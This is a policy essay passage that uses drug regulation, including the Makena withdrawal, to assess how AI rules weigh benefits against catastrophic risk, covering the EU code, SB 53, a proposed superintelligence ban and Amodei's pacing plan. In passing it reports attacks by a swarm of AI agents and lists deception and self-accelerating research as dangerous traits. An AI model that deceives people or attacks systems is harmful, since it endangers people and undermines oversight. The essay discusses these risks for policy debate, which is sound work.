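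Makena, a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby, shows how the route can go wrong. In the 463-person trial behind its approval, about 37% of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on a placebo. Premature birth was a surrogate for what parents and doctors cared about most, the baby's health. The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 and required a second trial.

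That trial, of about 1,700 women, reported its results in 2019. In the Makena group, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. Serious complications or death affected 5.6% of babies in the Makena group and 5.0% in the placebo group. Chance could easily explain both differences. The trial therefore showed no benefit on either the surrogate or babies' health, so the first trial's result may have been a fluke. The 55% rate in that earlier trial's placebo group was unusually high.

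The company replied that most women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth. FDA staff looked separately at American women and at those with higher risks and found no benefit in either group. In October 2020 the agency proposed withdrawing Makena, but it did not do so until April 2023, after a public hearing. Women could still receive the injections for about four years after the trial failed.

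Makena's maker formally had the burden of proof throughout, but once the drug was on the market, the company benefited from every delay. In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and it also made withdrawal quicker. Quicker withdrawal would have helped more with Makena, because its confirmatory trial had begun before approval and still took about nine years.

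A regulator could give AI models provisional approval based on benchmark scores, but the Makena case suggests that this approval should expire automatically unless the developer produces better evidence. A developer could easily withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that people have already downloaded. Anthropic turned off two models within hours in June 2026, when the US government used export controls against them.

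### A trial for a general-purpose model

A drug trial tests one product, for one condition, against a stated alternative. A trial of an AI model would need the same three things. The randomized comparison of research teams suggested earlier for drug discovery would have all three if the developer named the outcome in advance. Hospitals could test a claim about diagnosis in the same way, by counting how many patients recover rather than how many answers the model gets right.

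The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. A general-purpose model has too many uses to test. The FDA approves a drug for the uses on its label, and companies may not advertise it for other uses, though doctors can prescribe it for them. Nearly every use of a frontier model would be off-label. Developers also replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 two months after it announced Mythos Preview, whereas a phase 3 drug trial can take years. By the time a trial of a model ended, few people might still be using that model.

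The larger difference is who bears the risk. A cancer patient may accept a dangerous drug because they stand to benefit from it. A catastrophe from AI would also kill people who never used the model. No trial of a few thousand users could measure a one-in-10,000 chance of such a catastrophe. Some of the danger comes before any sale, when the developer trains the model or uses it internally. Drug law addresses this kind of danger by requiring a company to send the FDA its plans before it first tests a new drug in people, and the agency has 30 days to block the test.

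Because of these problems, regulators cannot demand that developers prove the value of every use. But a developer should still have to prove any benefit it cites to justify a catastrophic risk. If a company says its model is worth the danger because it will speed up medicine, a regulator could ask for a trial of that claim and ignore any claim the company has not tested.

### AI rules that test only risk

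In Europe, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale accidents and misuse. The EU's AI Act classes a model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

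A signatory promises to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. It writes its own criteria, normally as tiers of model capability. It must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and explain to the Commission's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

The code's rules on risk acceptance do not require evidence of benefit or direct companies to accept more risk from more useful models. A company might still try to include benefits in the criteria it writes, but it would have to justify those criteria as a way of keeping risk acceptable, and a promise of new medicines would not do that. The AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026, could reject the criteria.

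The AI Act counts benefits in a few other places. Before adding a use of AI to its list of high-risk uses, the Commission must consider how large and how likely the benefits of that use are. For exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health, national authorities can also allow a high-risk system into service before its usual assessment. In both cases a public authority weighs the benefits. These provisions cover particular uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, and don't let the developer of a general-purpose model justify a risk of catastrophe by pointing to benefits such as cures.

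California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and models above a set training size must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

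SB 53 sets no limit on risk and gives no official the power to stop a release. Its opening findings describe AI's potential benefits for medicine, wildfire prevention and climate science, but it does not require developers to demonstrate them. Each company writes its own framework, so it may count benefits in its own favour, as Anthropic does in its policy. The law also allows for *marginal risk* in the company's favour, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from information that is already publicly available in a similar form.

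The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but has no equivalent rule for benefits. A developer could face a fine of up to $1 million for understating its model's danger, but it could be punished for falsely claiming a medical breakthrough to justify that danger only if it broke another law, such as one protecting consumers or investors.

### Setting a limit on risk, with or without benefits

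A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm may be before an activity becomes unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have at most a one in a billion chance of occurring per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk of killing any given member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

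Figures like these are hard to apply to AI because a nuclear plant endangers a limited number of people, while human extinction would kill everyone. Under the British standard for individual risk, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would be broadly acceptable, yet it means about 8,000 expected deaths a year. Aaronson would accept a risk of up to 2%. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 20 times the yearly risk that British regulators call unacceptable.

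Regulators can consider benefits when they set a threshold, and Koessler and colleagues call benefits "the key consideration" in that choice. A developer might also want to exceed the threshold for a particularly valuable product. Aviation rules do not usually allow this, so an airline cannot fly a less safe aeroplane because its passengers' trips are more important. Drug regulators do allow it, and they accept side effects from chemotherapy that they would never accept from a headache pill.

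Ignoring benefits when applying the limit prevents a company from justifying a larger risk whenever it has an exciting model, and it avoids the need for forecasts that nobody can check. The drawback is that a model that might save millions of lives faces the same limit as one that writes better advertisements. The British nuclear rules offer a compromise by setting two limits. Above the upper limit, benefits cannot normally justify the risk. Between the two, society tolerates some risk for the sake of the benefits, as long as the operator reduces it as far as is reasonably practicable.

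That arrangement suits frontier AI better than the drug model does, because the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it. Benefits would still matter, but only within a limit that a public body had set before anyone knew which company's product would come close to it. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators are the most legitimate body to set that limit.

They do not think regulators should rely on risk thresholds alone yet, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. A strict numerical limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates, as the argument over Fouchier's laboratory suggests. For now they recommend using a risk threshold to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without particular safeguards, then testing for those capabilities. A regulator might decide, for instance, that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by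 more than a set amount, and then estimate how much laboratory help from the model would push the risk past that limit. The resulting capability thresholds would resemble those in company safety policies, but each would have a stated reason for its level.

Specialists have not settled whether "risk" should include benefits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, counts only the probability and severity of harm. A company using ISO 31000 could treat a delayed product as a risk alongside an accident. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to Guide 51 because protecting human life is the main aim.

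One paper finds unsolved problems at every stage of risk management, including setting the criteria for acceptable risk and deciding whether to deploy. Most existing AI standards were written for narrow systems and start from a product's intended purpose. Developers of general models also have to anticipate uses they never intended, and most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. A developer who cannot list a model's uses cannot add up their value either. The paper leaves solutions to the people who would have to apply them.

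### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Some lawmakers think the most powerful AI would be unacceptable whatever safeguards it had. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a short summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as either AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, or AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their legal existence.

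The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The pause would end then even if no one had learned to make AI safer. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. Drug law similarly requires companies to submit their plans to the FDA before the first human trial. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), so it would stay in place regardless of the evidence unless Congress changed the law.

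The sponsors' summary of the bill does not mention forgone benefits. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". He is therefore assuming that less powerful systems can deliver much of the medical benefit. The record of specialised AI partly supports that assumption, but the support is weaker for diseases that existing tools have not helped anyone understand. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, an OpenAI safety researcher who supports the bill, accepted that the benefits could be enormous. He told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

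The bill may cover much more than Casar suggested. It also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. These traits include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving people, and the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article opposing the bill, points out that the sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". On that reading, the ban would cover models that hospitals and health agencies already use.

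This is a serious flaw because taking away a working tool does immediate, measurable harm. The US ban on dangerous pathogen research also relies on a broad list of outcomes, but its footnote lets officials weigh medical benefits. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI. That bill would threaten fewer existing benefits, but only if it defined recursive self-improvement. Reason found that the September bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

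Even people who share the sponsors' fears disagree about making the ban permanent. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long called for an AI agency and could accept a pause of several years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. A pause can end when researchers have better methods of control, so the benefits could still come later. If researchers never developed those methods, though, Marcus's pause would have the same result as the ban.

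President Trump objects to any slowdown. He told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". If China would build it anyway, an American ban would forgo the benefits without removing the danger. To address this objection, the bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Neither is certain to work, and the bill's pause would start whether or not they were in place.

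### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei wants AI development to continue at a slower pace. In his September essay, he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that recent attacks by a swarm of OpenAI's agents showed what a more capable group could do. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then, but that an extra year or two of safety work now could greatly reduce the risk.

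Amodei takes the cost of delay seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he expects progress to "still seem fast" under his plan, so most of the benefits would be delayed somewhat rather than lost. A rough calculation supports him. In the invented example of a model that might speed up medicine, a year's delay led to 600,000 more expected deaths. Cutting the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million of the people now alive, so a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by only a hundredth of a point.

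*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Amodei called a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead and partly because of AI's benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

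That last promise puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution. Under it, the company continues development unless it sees convincing evidence that safe AI is impossible, whereas the FDA keeps a drug off the market until it sees convincing evidence that the drug works.

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait gives evaluators time to test the model, but it ends on schedule whatever they find. It would protect people better if evaluators could extend it when a test went badly or was unfinished.

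According to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, Trump said that slowing down would give China an advantage and called the idea a "sick conspiracy". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself when Anthropic is winning and preparing to sell shares. This objection applies more to Anthropic's voluntary steps than to the laws Amodei wants, though a law modelled on one company's practices could also suit that company best.

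Mowshowitz is sympathetic to much of the plan but complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts AI's great potential instead of arguing for it. Leicht argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that "pacing" has no agreed meaning, so its supporters can promise benefits that no actual rule would produce. Claims about the benefits of slowing down need evidence too. Amodei could supply some by saying which safety problems he expects researchers to solve in the extra time and how outsiders would know they had solved them.

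The economic objection is that a lot of money now depends on rapid progress. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls building AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history. A slowdown could hurt investors and workers, and a regulator should count those losses. But the money already spent is not evidence that the next model will benefit the public. Investors do not seem to have expected much harm from Anthropic's short delays, as its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

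### Who loses when the evidence is missing

Courts can also hold developers liable for harm. Amodei wants new rules to leave existing liability in place, so that companies pay when they fail to take reasonable care. In American negligence law, a court can consider how useful an activity was when it decides whether a risk was reasonable, so evidence of benefit may help a developer's defence. However, the injured person usually has to prove that the company was at fault, and can do so only after the harm has happened. A company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

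| Rule | What the developer must show | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law | The drug works and its benefits outweigh its risks | The drug stays off the market |
| EU code of practice | The risks are acceptable under criteria the developer wrote | The developer should not proceed |
| SB 53 | It has published a safety framework and follows it | The release can go ahead |
| Proposed superintelligence ban | For advanced AI outside the ban, compliance with rules still to be written | Approval is withheld |
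| Negligence law | Nothing before release | The injured person usually loses the case |

Those who lose out when evidence is missing have the strongest reason to produce it. Drug companies, for example, pay for large trials because they cannot sell their drugs without them. AI developers already spend heavily on testing for dangers, which their own policies and the EU's rules require. They have published far less evidence of benefits, and no AI rule now in force in Europe or California would hold back a frontier model because its developer lacked such evidence.
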